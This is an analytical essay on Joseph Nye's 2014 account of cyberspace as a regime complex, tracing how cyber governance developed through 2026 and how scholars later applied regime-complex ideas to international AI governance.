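# Joseph Nye's cyber regime complex and its use as a model for international AI governance

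## Nye's 2014 account of cyber governance

A regime complex is a loosely connected set of international institutions and rules that deal with the same subject without any single authority over them. Political scientists coined the term in 2004 for the rules on seeds and other plant genetic material, and later applied it to climate change. Joseph Nye applied it to cyberspace in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014). Scholars of AI governance have since adopted the idea, though they draw more on the climate work than on Nye's.

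Nye (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who taught at Harvard for about six decades and served in the Carter and Clinton administrations, where much of his work concerned nuclear weapons. He and Robert Keohane wrote *Power and Interdependence* (1977), a founding text on cooperation between states. Outside the field, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's obituary, he is better known for the phrase "soft power", the ability to get what one wants by attraction instead of force or payment.

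Nye wrote the cyber paper for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, a two-year inquiry launched in January 2014 by two think tanks, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada and Chatham House in London. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the Commission, and Nye was one of its 29 members. His paper came out in May 2014 as the first in the Commission's series. The Commission's final report, *One Internet* (2016), reprinted his map of the field and used his vocabulary to describe it.

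### The dispute in Dubai

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, brought delegates from 151 states to Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone traffic. But the underlying dispute was over how much say the ITU should have in running the internet.

The rival institution was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company under US law that manages domain names and the top level of numeric addresses. In 2012 it still answered in part to the US Commerce Department. Authoritarian governments and many developing countries disliked that, and expected to do better in the ITU, where states vote in blocs. Western governments preferred a multi-stakeholder process, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. They feared the ITU would be too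 cumbersome.

The dispute arose over a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty* (Khalil, 2012) reports that the head of the US delegation refused to sign because he saw an attempt to insert government control, while the ITU's secretary-general insisted that the treaty had no provisions on the internet.

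Nye describes the outcome as a vote of 89 to 55 against the Western governments, but the figures count the states that signed and those that did not. The ITU's record, *Conference concludes in Dubai*, reports that 89 states signed on the last day. The conference chairman said that 55 did not sign, and that some of them only wanted to consult at home first. The 55 were therefore a less unified group than the losing side of a vote would be. Delegates voted only on a clause in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services.

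Commentators nonetheless saw two camps. Klimburg (2013), in *The Internet Yalta*, compared the Dubai meeting to the Allies' Yalta conference of February 1945 and suggested that a long "Internet Cold War" between authoritarian and liberal democratic countries might have begun there. Nye thought such fears were overstated. Some of the states that opposed the West in Dubai were developing countries worried about sovereignty or their telephone companies' income, and help building their networks might win them over. The United States and Europe were also divided over privacy, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had widened that split.

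His larger objection was that a contest between the ITU and ICANN would decide less than it appeared to. Names and numbers are a small part of internet governance, which is only one part of cyber governance. The outcome would settle very little about the other parts, such as espionage, crime, warfare and networks that never touch the public internet.

### From plant genes to cyberspace

Nye started with a definition from earlier work on international cooperation, in which a regime is the set of "principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern issue areas in international affairs". Norms are shared expectations about appropriate behaviour. A regime differs from a mere collection of norms because it has some hierarchy among them, so it is reasonably clear which rule takes precedence.

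The institutions that govern an issue often have no hierarchy among them. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) examines how plant genes went from being the common heritage of mankind to being property during the twentieth century. The rules came from five separate sources: a convention on plant breeders' rights, two agreements under the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres with its own seed banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the biodiversity convention. Raustiala and Victor called this a regime complex, an array of partially overlapping, non-hierarchical institutions governing one issue area. An agreement in one forum was not automatically binding in another. They expected governments to go forum shopping, meaning to choose whichever body suited them best, and they expected the rules to contradict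 each other where the regimes met. They also expected negotiators to cover these contradictions with broad language and leave the details to those implementing the rules.

Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, interpreted the idea of a regime complex more favorably. They also placed regime complexes on a scale of integration, which they had already set out in a 2010 draft. One end is a fully integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules. The other is a scattered set of institutions with no identifiable core and weak or non-existent links between them. A regime complex falls somewhere in the middle, with connections between its narrow regimes but no overall architecture. Keohane and Victor argue that states build an integrated institution only when nearly all the most powerful states want sufficiently similar things across a broad area. Those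 states did not agree enough on climate, and the result was a UN convention surrounded by clubs of large economies, World Bank funds and bilateral deals.

Nye adopted this scale almost word for word. He describes a regime complex as a loosely coupled set of regimes, between a single legal instrument and full fragmentation, and places cyber governance about halfway. The links between issues are weak enough for states to cooperate on one while disputing another. Keohane and Victor had found no clear core in climate governance, but Nye saw one in cyber governance, a coherent regime for domain names and technical standards.

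### The oval map

To show the range of bodies involved, Nye drew an oval containing about twenty labelled clusters of institutions. They include ICANN, the engineers' standards bodies, the ITU, the UN's groups of governmental experts, the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, computer emergency response teams, corporate decisions about routing and content, campaigning organisations, and the "Five Eyes" alliance of English-speaking intelligence services.

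Nye's map includes several bodies whose main work has little to do with computers, such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Intellectual Property Organization. He points out that the actors at the oval's edge hold their power outside the cyber field but still shape what happens within it. A trade agreement, for instance, might settle a dispute over privacy. He connects this with "contested multilateralism", Julia Morse and Keohane's term for dissatisfied actors using existing institutions against each other or setting up rival ones. When the Global Commission on Internet Governance reprinted the map, it added its own concern that such outsiders are often tempted to pursue their aims by tampering with the internet's technical architecture.

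Nye said that the labels on his map were often arbitrary and that the map was deliberately incomplete. As an inventory, it helps counter the idea that two organisations were fighting over everything, but it does not show how strongly any two clusters affect each other.

### Four measures and seven issues

The more original part of the paper is a comparison of seven issues on four measures.

Depth is the hierarchical coherence of the rules on an issue, meaning whether there is an overarching set of compatible rules that reinforce each other, even if nobody obeys them. Breadth is the number of states and other actors that have accepted the rules, whether or not they follow them. Fabric describes who controls the issue. It is tight where states do and loose where companies, engineers or other non-state actors do. Compliance is how widely actors follow the rules. Unlike the other three dimensions,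 fabric has no better or worse end. A loose fabric is also different from loose coupling, which concerns the links between issues.

Nye rated the issues as follows.

| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Compliance | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | High | High | High | Loose |
| Crime | High | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
| Human rights | Medium | Medium | Low | Loose |
| Privacy | Medium | Low | Mixed | Mixed |
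| War and sabotage | Medium | Low | Low | Tight |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Low | Mixed |
| Content control | Low | Low | Low | Loose |

Domain names and standards make up the core regime. Non-state bodies do most of the governing. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, avoids formal votes and goes by "rough consensus and running code". Governments can speak in ICANN but cannot vote. Yet the rules are coherent and nearly everyone follows them, because everyone wants to stay connected and the early American standards have become hard to abandon. Many governments resented ICANN's tie to Washington, but Nye observed that none had yet found it would gain by ceasing to comply.

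Cybercrime governance has high depth because it has a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention signed in Budapest. By 2014, 42 states had ratified it, which Nye counts as medium breadth. Russia and China objected to the treaty's European origin and to obligations they saw as intrusions on their sovereignty. Some poorer countries thought that enforcement would be expensive and that few domestic companies would benefit. Compliance also suffers because firms that have been robbed often prefer to absorb the loss quietly rather than damage their reputation by reporting it. Nye thought that states might still cooperate along the lines of extradition law, acting only on conduct that is a crime in both countries.

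By contrast, states control the area of war, so its fabric is tight, and it inherits an old body of law in the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict. A UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2013 that such law applies in cyberspace, but it is much harder to say what the law requires there. A group of NATO legal scholars had written the Tallinn Manual to work out what proportionality or collateral damage would mean for a cyber attack, but few states outside the alliance accepted it because of its NATO origin. Nye's evidence on how states behaved was mixed. The Stuxnet virus had disrupted Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and attackers had flooded networks with traffic during Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. But the United States had reportedly held back from cyber attacks in Iraq and Libya because it could not be sure of sparing civilians.

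Nye's ratings are approximate. He gives no thresholds for high, medium or low, and his text often differs from his table. He rates compliance on war as low in the table but mixed in the text. He gives human rights medium depth and breadth in the table but concludes in the text that the issue lacks both. Privacy has medium depth in the table but lacks depth in the text, and he calls the fabric of crime and of espionage mixed in one place and loose in the other. Five of the seven rows therefore have at least one doubtful cell, and only domain names and content control are consistent. The table is an informed person's rough sorting of the field. It is reliable enough to show the contrast between its top row and the rest, but a later change from "low" to "medium" in one cell would mean very little.

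The measures also leave out the links between rows, since each applies within a single row. Nye's whole case rests on those links being loose, which he supports only with examples.

### The case for loose coupling

Nye's argument starts from the differences in the table. Cyber governance, like climate governance, combines many cooperation problems. Following Keohane and Victor, Nye holds that three forces determine how far the rules on these problems will integrate: how interests line up, what states gain by linking issues, and how they manage uncertainty. A single body of rules would have to cover both domain names, where states want much the same thing, and content control, where they want opposite things. Russia and China, for example, use the term "information security" to include the censorship of material that the US constitution protects.

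If the issues are handled separately, a dispute over one need not prevent cooperation on another. China and the United States can do business over the internet while they disagree about human rights, and countries can pursue criminals together while they spy on each other. Nye's second point is that separate arrangements can adjust piece by piece when technology is changing fast, and this flexibility makes up for their lack of coherence. Third, small groups of like-minded states can try out a norm without waiting for the rest, and extend it later if it works.

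Nye therefore thought that a special treaty limited to the core of the internet might make sense, because interference with domain names and standards could break up the internet itself. He thought a treaty for the whole of cyberspace could be counterproductive. He does not explain how, but presumably a single negotiation would delay an agreement on crime that most governments would sign until they also agreed on censorship, which they never will. Nye (2017) held the same position in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, where he wrote that a regime complex may be more robust "when linkages are not too tight", and that an overarching UN treaty was incompatible with such flexibility "at this point".

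I would put more weight on the objections than Nye does.

Nye quotes the sentence in which Keohane and Victor praise adaptability and flexibility, but in the preceding sentence of their abstract, they claim advantages for a regime complex only "if it meets specified criteria". In their January 2010 summary of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, they list six criteria: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability and epistemic quality (roughly, rules that fit the science and that people can correct). They also warn that dispersed institutions can produce chaos, extra veto points and gridlock, and they rate the climate complex of the time low on all six criteria. Nye does not assess cyber governance as a whole against such criteria.

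Keeping issues separate also has a disadvantage, because it rules out bargains in which one state gives way on crime and another on privacy. Gains from linking issues in this way are one of the three forces in Nye's own explanation. By 2017 he had partly conceded the problem by calling for a strategy of "mutual reinforcement" between agreements.

The weakest step in Nye's account is the hope that small groups' norms will spread. His best example is trade, where the United States, Europe and Japan formed a club inside the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and later extended its deals to a much larger membership. But GATT had general rules of reciprocity and most-favoured-nation treatment, which extended concessions from a few members to the rest. Keohane and Victor use GATT as an example of an integrated regime. Cyber governance had no comparable rules for spreading agreements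 outside its core.

### Three theories of how regimes change

Nye compared three theories to judge where the complex was heading. Realists hold that the most powerful state creates and maintains a regime because it gains the most from order and can discipline free riders. The regime decays when that state's power declines. China already had twice as many internet users as the United States, and Washington had just announced that it would loosen its supervision of ICANN, so a realist would expect fragmentation.

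Liberal institutionalists explain regimes by the self-interest of all the states involved. States keep up a regime because it makes agreements easier to reach, supplies information and helps expose cheating. This explains why there is a regime for domain names, where the perceived gains are high, but none for espionage, where interests diverge. Constructivists ask how states come to see their interests as they do. Communities of experts, such as the internet's engineers, shape what officials learn. On this view, norms in a young field will be unsettled for a while, as they were in the early decades of nuclear weapons.

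Nye regarded the three explanations as complementary but expected more from the second and third. He thought American decline was exaggerated, since eight of the ten largest information companies were American and giving up oversight of ICANN could strengthen the multi-stakeholder model. He also pointed out that the trade and non-proliferation regimes had outlasted American pre-eminence in their fields. This is a fair answer to the crude version of realism. But the institutionalist explanation is also weak, because Nye offered no measure of states' interests apart from the cooperation those interests are supposed to explain.

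### What Nye expected

Nye made several predictions in his conclusions, all without dates, although he began by saying that prediction was impossible in such a new field. The tests in the right-hand column follow from his wording, but he did not propose them himself.

| Subject | Nye's expectation in 2014 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace as a whole | No single overarching regime "any time soon"; the complex continues, with issues moving at different speeds and some going backwards | One institution or treaty with binding rules across most of the seven issues, or a collapse of the core |
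| Domain names and standards | States' own interests discourage a break-up; fears of authoritarian control after the US steps back are exaggerated | A major state leaves the common system, or governments use it to censor addresses |
| Crime | Ripe for agreement between states, if only on legal and forensic help | No new agreement, and no growth in the old one |
| War | Perhaps no formal arms control, but declared policies, confidence-building measures and rough rules of the road | A verified arms control treaty, or no shared rules at all |
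| Privacy | Possible compromises through trade negotiations | Settlements that come from courts or privacy regulators, with trade talks playing no part |
| Content control | Copyright measures remain contentious at home and abroad | A broadly accepted international settlement |
| New norms generally | Like-minded states may act first and try to extend their rules later | Norms that start in universal negotiations, or clubs whose rules never travel |

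Nye offered no comparable forecast for espionage or human rights. Several of his forecasts for other issues are hard to prove wrong, because "ripe for" and "may" allow almost any result. The privacy forecast is the exception, because Nye named the kind of forum in which he thought a compromise might emerge and gave a candidate, the trade and investment partnership that the United States and the European Union were then negotiating.

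## What became of cyber governance after 2014

### Domain names

Nye's forecast on domain names is the easiest to check, because it concerned a step Washington had just announced. The US Commerce Department supervised ICANN's upkeep of the internet's root, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .ru, under a contract that lapsed at the end of September 2016. ICANN has since answered to a community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments. Critics in Congress had warned that authoritarian states would use the change to censor their opponents' addresses, but Nye thought this fear was exaggerated.

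Within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Russia had passed a law in 2019 that provides for a national domain name system, but it still uses the common root, as do China and Iran. Governments that want to censor have easier means that don't require ICANN's help. Iran, for example, cut off nearly all of its international internet traffic for about a week in November 2019.

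In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of internet governance. It left ICANN's functions unchanged and gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting with no power to make decisions. So Nye's forecast has held. But near-universal compliance with the rules of the domain name system is less impressive than it looks, because a state can follow all of them and still filter whatever it likes at home.

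### Two treaties on crime

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 42 parties when Nye called the subject ripe for agreement. By 2 June 2026 it had 82, with another 13 states invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Of the fourteen newest parties, all but New Zealand are developing countries, and seven are African. Nye had reported that poorer countries saw little to gain from the treaty, but they account for most of its recent growth.

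Closer cooperation is moving more slowly. A second protocol to the convention, open for signature since May 2022, would let investigators ask service providers in another country directly for some kinds of data. By June 2026, only four states had ratified it, one short of the number needed for it to take effect, and another 48 had signed but not ratified it.

Russia never accepted the Budapest Convention and pressed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States has not signed it. The convention needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications at the start of December 2026.

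All three ratifications come with conditions, listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, citing Islamic law and its social values. Azerbaijan will treat some of the offences as crimes only if they cause serious harm. Vietnam will use the treaty for extradition only with states that do the same. All three rejected the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. The database lists no formal objections from other states to these reservations. The loudest objections to the treaty itself have come from civil society groups and technology companies, which worry about surveillance and free expression.

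The two overlapping treaties look like contested multilateralism, and Russia did turn to the UN to create a rival to the Budapest Convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that Russia asked for a treaty against political offences but got one against hacking and fraud, which it now plans to ratify with reservations. The hacking offences in the UN text largely follow Budapest. Extradition normally requires that both countries punish the conduct, as Nye had suggested. France, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom belong to the older treaty and have signed the newer one. Budapest's rules therefore spread well beyond its members through a forum that its opponents had chosen, which is better evidence for Nye's hope that small groups' norms would spread than anything he had in 2014.

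The dispute has since moved to a supplementary protocol, which states are due to discuss in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, and to make payment and advertising firms potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia proposes a longer list of offences, including extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they accept new offences.

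If Russia and China succeed, a treaty on crime will also cover content control. Loose coupling was supposed to keep the two issues separate, but nothing in a regime complex prevents a determined government from linking them again.

### War and sabotage

States soon produced the rough rules that Nye had expected. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts completed a set of 11 voluntary norms, which the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research database, describes as non-binding. One norm is that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, and another protects computer emergency response teams. That December the General Assembly unanimously called on all members to be guided by the group's report, according to the UN disarmament office's *Information security fact sheet*.

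The next group failed in June 2017 because its members could not agree on three legal points, which Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists as the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts, the right of self-defence, and the law of armed conflict. Cuba objected openly, and Russia and China reportedly did too. The article treats their refusal as political, on the grounds that no competent lawyer could deny that such law applies. Cuba argued that the wording would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and help strong states justify the use of force. Both arguments have some merit. The 2013 agreement that international law applies had not settled what it allows a victim state to do, and states with large arsenals gain most from a permissive interpretation.

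In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies to discuss the same subject, an American-backed group of 25 experts and a Russian-backed working group open to every member. Both sides were forum shopping. This did less damage than one might expect, since both bodies reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the existing norms. A second open working group then met until July 2025. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) credits it with a global directory of contacts between governments and a plan for a permanent successor.

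That successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in July 2026, and UNODA lists its first thematic meetings for 7–11 December. It replaced the temporary groups, but some states still think the existing rules only need to be implemented, while others want new binding law. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that this disagreement now takes place in a permanent body where the consensus rule gives every state a veto. In July the Russian delegation again pressed for binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason.

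States have probably accepted less than the unanimous votes suggest. Only 37 have published a view on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026).

The gap between the norms and what states do is wider still. In December 2015, the month of the General Assembly's vote, an attack on Ukraine's power grid left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. Russia, which Western governments blame for the attack, had helped to write the norms. Nye noted in 2017 that Russia might argue that a peacetime norm did not apply to its conflict with Ukraine, and that nobody had raised the attack as a possible breach.

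On 23 June 2017, the American delegate, Markoff, expressed regret at the UN group's failure (*Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, 2017). Four days later, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to shipping lines, drug makers and hospitals in many countries. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military. In February 2022, as the invasion of Ukraine began, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Western governments attributed that attack to Russia too.

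The norms do not cover some other conduct. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had established lasting access to US power, water and transport networks. The *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that the United States had planted code in Russia's grid. The norm on infrastructure covers only damage, and planted code does none until somebody uses it. Nye explained that whether a program counts as a weapon depends on its owner's intent, so a ban on possession would be close to unworkable. States therefore wrote norms that protect certain targets.

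Norms may have an effect even though some governments violate them, since an attack that a government decides against leaves no public trace. But Nye's cases of restraint, in Iraq and Libya, predate the 2015 norms. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, judges that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to devise rules. Governments at the July 2026 session said the lines between state operations, criminal gangs and politically motivated hackers were increasingly blurred, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

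### Spying, privacy and speech

In May 2015, Nye expected agreements on espionage to take longer than those on other issues (*Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?*, 2015). Four months later, in September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a limited agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for political or military purposes.

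The evidence on whether the agreement held is mixed for the first year or so and poor after that. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that successful break-ins by China-based groups had fallen markedly. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army, so the agreement may have confirmed a change already under way. The hackers may also have become harder to detect.

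In March 2018, *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* (Nye 2018) still used the agreement as an example of a norm that others might later join. Ten days later, the US Trade Representative reported that China was still stealing from American companies' networks. That office was building a case for tariffs, so it had an interest in the finding. But in December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and several allied governments said that China had broken its commitments.

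Privacy did not develop as Nye forecast. The transatlantic trade talks he had named stalled in 2016, and the main decisions came from elsewhere. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. The current arrangement, from 2023, rests on a European Commission decision and an American executive order. On content control, no broad settlement has appeared, as Nye expected, and the Budapest states themselves are divided. Only 38 of the 82 had joined its protocol against racist and xenophobic material by June 2026, and the United States and the United Kingdom had not even signed it. On human rights, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, had by 2025 recorded fifteen consecutive years of decline in internet freedom.

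### Nye's later defence and the case for a treaty

By 2017, Nye had broadened what he counted as a restraint on states. His paper that year arranged these restraints in a grid by how formal they are and how many states they cover.

| Membership | Agreements | State practice | Norms and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ICANN | Routing practices and exchanges | UN expert groups |
| A group of states | Budapest Convention | Habits of like-minded states | G20, regional organisations |
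| Two states | US–China deal on commercial spying | Mutual dependence, self-restraint | Confidence-building measures, US–Russia hotline |

Nye called the whole grid a regime complex. He gave three reasons why a state might restrain itself even without a world government to force it: fear of unforeseen consequences, damage to its reputation, and pressure at home. Progress in one cell could reinforce another. The US–China deal, for example, reappeared in a G20 statement and in China's agreements with other countries. The grid is a useful reminder that the UN is only one place where restraint can develop. But it also defines governance very loosely, because it includes "self-restraint" even when no rule has caused it.

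In his 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye answered the sceptics. He argued that a violation can weaken a norm if nobody responds, but does not make it irrelevant. Norms give other states a standard for holding the offender to account and help them recruit allies for a response. He also noted that norms take decades to develop, citing the roughly two decades between Hiroshima and the first big nuclear treaties. He wanted Washington to back the norms with deterrence in the meantime.

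The argument about accountability is good. The NotPetya and Viasat attacks both led to joint public accusations, and a shared standard makes those easier to organise. The argument about time is weaker. In 2014 Nye compared the state of learning about cyberspace to about 1960 in the nuclear age. By that comparison, a counterpart to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been due in 2022. He admitted in 2017 that the theory of how norms mature has no timescale and no guarantee that they will mature at all. The theory therefore gives no way to tell whether norms are maturing "slowly but steadily" or not at all.

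The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argued for a formal treaty, an approach Nye thought unpromising. Her article *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (2018) addresses the usual objections that nobody could verify a treaty on cyber weapons and that technology would change too fast for it. She replies that negotiators in other fields of arms control faced similar obstacles, none of them insurmountable. She also disputes the common belief that cyberspace favours the attacker. If defence has the advantage, states give up less by renouncing attack, so agreement becomes easier.

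This last point matters most, because Nye's 2014 paper assumed that offence was cheaper than defence. The record since then partly supports both Nye and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. Break-ins remain common and cheap, but engineers restored Ukraine's power within hours after a cyberattack in 2015, and most of the country's networks kept running through the attacks of 2022. On verification, Nye's own historical example supports Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's position more than his. He notes that the ban on biological weapons has very weak verification and that the Soviet Union cheated on it, yet he credits it with forcing states that want such weapons to work in secret and risk condemnation. A binding ban on attacks against civilian targets could have the same effect without inspection of computer code.

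The obstacles to a binding cyber treaty are mostly political. In 2017, government experts at the UN could not agree on how existing international law applies to cyberspace. Russia, which has pushed hardest for a treaty, has also used such talks to seek control over information. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni shows that the technical objections to a treaty are weaker than governments claim, but answering them does not produce a text that both the United States and Russia would sign.

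### How the forecasts fared

| Subject | Did rules and institutions develop as Nye expected? | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace as a whole | Yes: no single regime, and the core survived | Differs widely by issue |
| Domain names and standards | Yes | Compliance stayed high, at little cost to states that censor |
| Crime | Largely: Budapest nearly doubled, but the UN treaty is not in force | No clear reduction; states still rank ransomware among the worst threats |
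| War | Yes: norms and a contact directory, no arms control treaty | Little visible restraint, and several serious breaches |
| Privacy | No: courts and regulators took the lead | European law changed company practice, outside the route he named |
| Content control | Yes: still contentious | No common restraint |
| New norms generally | Mixed: Budapest's rules spread from a club, but rival powers negotiated the UN norms together | At best a temporary fall in commercial spying |

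The middle column makes Nye's forecasting look better than it was. His central forecast, that no single regime would replace the complex, would have come true whether the complex worked well or badly. Where powerful states disagree, a scattered set of institutions can last for decades because no one has the authority to replace it and each institution is useful to somebody. The complex's survival is therefore poor evidence that loose coupling helps states cooperate. A forecast about compliance would have been a better test, but on that subject Nye said only that some issues would progress and others regress.

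## How AI governance scholars took up the idea from 2020

In five works from 2020 to 2025, scholars and policy analysts applied the idea of scattered governance to AI. Two of the works briefly cite Nye's cyber paper and treat cyberspace as an example of what can go wrong. The other three don't draw on Nye. Two of those rely on general work about regime complexes and on the climate case, and the third bases its model on the internet.

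### One central body or many

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other treaties and organisations to examine six considerations for how AI governance should be structured. They defined centralisation as the degree to which an issue falls under one umbrella body. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental governance is much less so.

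Two of these favour centralisation. The first is political power. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The second is that institutions can work against each other when there is no central authority. For decades, for example, the ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

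Cihon and colleagues cite Nye's paper here to show that internet governance is diffuse, with separate venues for technical standards, crime, human rights and warfare. They add that the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses issues that cut across them, has no mandate even to consolidate principles. Nye had described the same dispersal but found advantages in it, so they are using his evidence to support an argument he did not make.

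The second consideration is cost, because hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements mean duplicate secretariats and reports, and constant travel. Poorer states and civil society groups cannot attend every meeting, and Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI governance.

One argument against centralisation is that agreements can take a long time to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Once established, a central body may also be too brittle to adapt, and it gives lobbyists a single target. But powerful actors can capture a scattered system too, because they can afford to send people to every forum.

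The other argument against centralisation is that strict rules deter states from joining, while wide membership weakens the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement settled for pledges with few legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval. Cihon and colleagues call this a trade-off between breadth and depth. By "depth" they mean strictness, whereas Nye means coherence. Domain names scored high on both of Nye's measures but are no exception to the trade-off, because the rules require very little of governments.

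Forum shopping can help or harm. A state may move an issue to another venue, abandon an organisation, create a new one, or play several against each other. The United States has led most of the successful attempts. Rich countries moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines, on the other hand, got their ban by leaving a stalled forum. In cyber governance, Russia's move to the UN had mixed results. It spread much of the Budapest Convention's content but opened the way to proposals for new speech offences.

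Policy coordination is the last of the six. A central body can prevent contradictory mandates, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller trade deals eventually came together in the WTO, but that took decades, which is a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Cihon and colleagues did not add these considerations up into a verdict for either side. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, and that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better attempts. Since they expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, they recommended monitoring it with three questions:

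- Conflict: how far do the principles and outputs of different institutions contradict each other over time?
- Coordination: are the institutions taking steps to complement each other?
- Catalyst: is the regime complex organising itself to fill gaps in governance?

They suggested answering these questions with expert surveys, network analysis and software that compares texts. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordination board could review the results, and governments could then decide whether to centralise further.

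The three questions cover the links between institutions, which Nye's four measures leave out, but unlike his measures they don't cover compliance. By 2021 cyber diplomacy would have done fairly well on all three, since the two rival UN bodies had reaffirmed the same norms, yet states had kept breaching them. Someone who used the questions to monitor AI governance could likewise get three reassuring answers without learning whether companies or armies had changed what they do.

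### Cyberspace as a cautionary tale

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, to oversee superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick observed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex instead and thought it suited AI.

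AI governance has to handle several tasks at once, such as explaining the science to policymakers and regulating military use, and different institutions can divide the work. Membership can vary by issue, so some talks include every state while others include only countries with relevant capabilities or shared values. Governments can also start with declarations and voluntary norms, without waiting years for a treaty.

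Klein and Patrick also name two disadvantages of a regime complex. Because nobody directs the whole, efforts may overlap, leave gaps or contradict each other, and governments become harder to hold accountable. A regime complex can also make rivalry worse, because dissatisfied states can go forum shopping or set up competing bodies. This second problem is contested multilateralism, for which they cite the same article by Morse and Keohane that Nye had used.

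They list climate, global health and cyberspace as existing regime complexes, citing Nye for cyberspace. But they treat cyberspace mainly as "a cautionary tale" in which disagreement between the great powers splintered governance. Their judgement is harsher than Nye's, since he put cyber governance about halfway along his scale.

Klein and Patrick can consistently recommend a regime complex for AI while rejecting the cyber regime complex as a model. They recommend the form because AI governance has many different jobs to do, and they blame the fragmentation of cyberspace on the quarrel between the major powers. Climate governance, whose treaties, funds and scientific panel they describe, is also a regime complex and gives them a more useful model. They still borrow from the part of cyber governance that Nye thought worked best, discussing ICANN as one way to give companies and civil society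 a formal role in setting standards.

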